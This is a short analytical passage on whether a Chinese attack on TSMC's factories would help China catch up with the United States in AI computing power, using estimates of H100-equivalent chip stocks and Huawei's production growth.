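Destroying TSMC's factories would also be a slow way for China to catch up, because the United States would keep the chips it already had. Epoch AI estimates that the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had 2 million. Huawei will add about 0.88 million in 2026. If the United States received no more chips and Huawei doubled its production every year, China would overtake it in the fourth year. If Huawei's production stayed the same, catching up would take 14 years. These estimates favour China, because Huawei still depends on stockpiled foreign memory and Bloomberg Economics expects a war to leave Chinese industry 30 percent short of chips. China would gain much more by capturing the factories intact, but TSMC would still need foreign machines, parts and materials that the United States and its allies could withhold. An attack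 to stop American AI would therefore make sense mainly to leaders who believed that the next year or two of its growth would be decisive.
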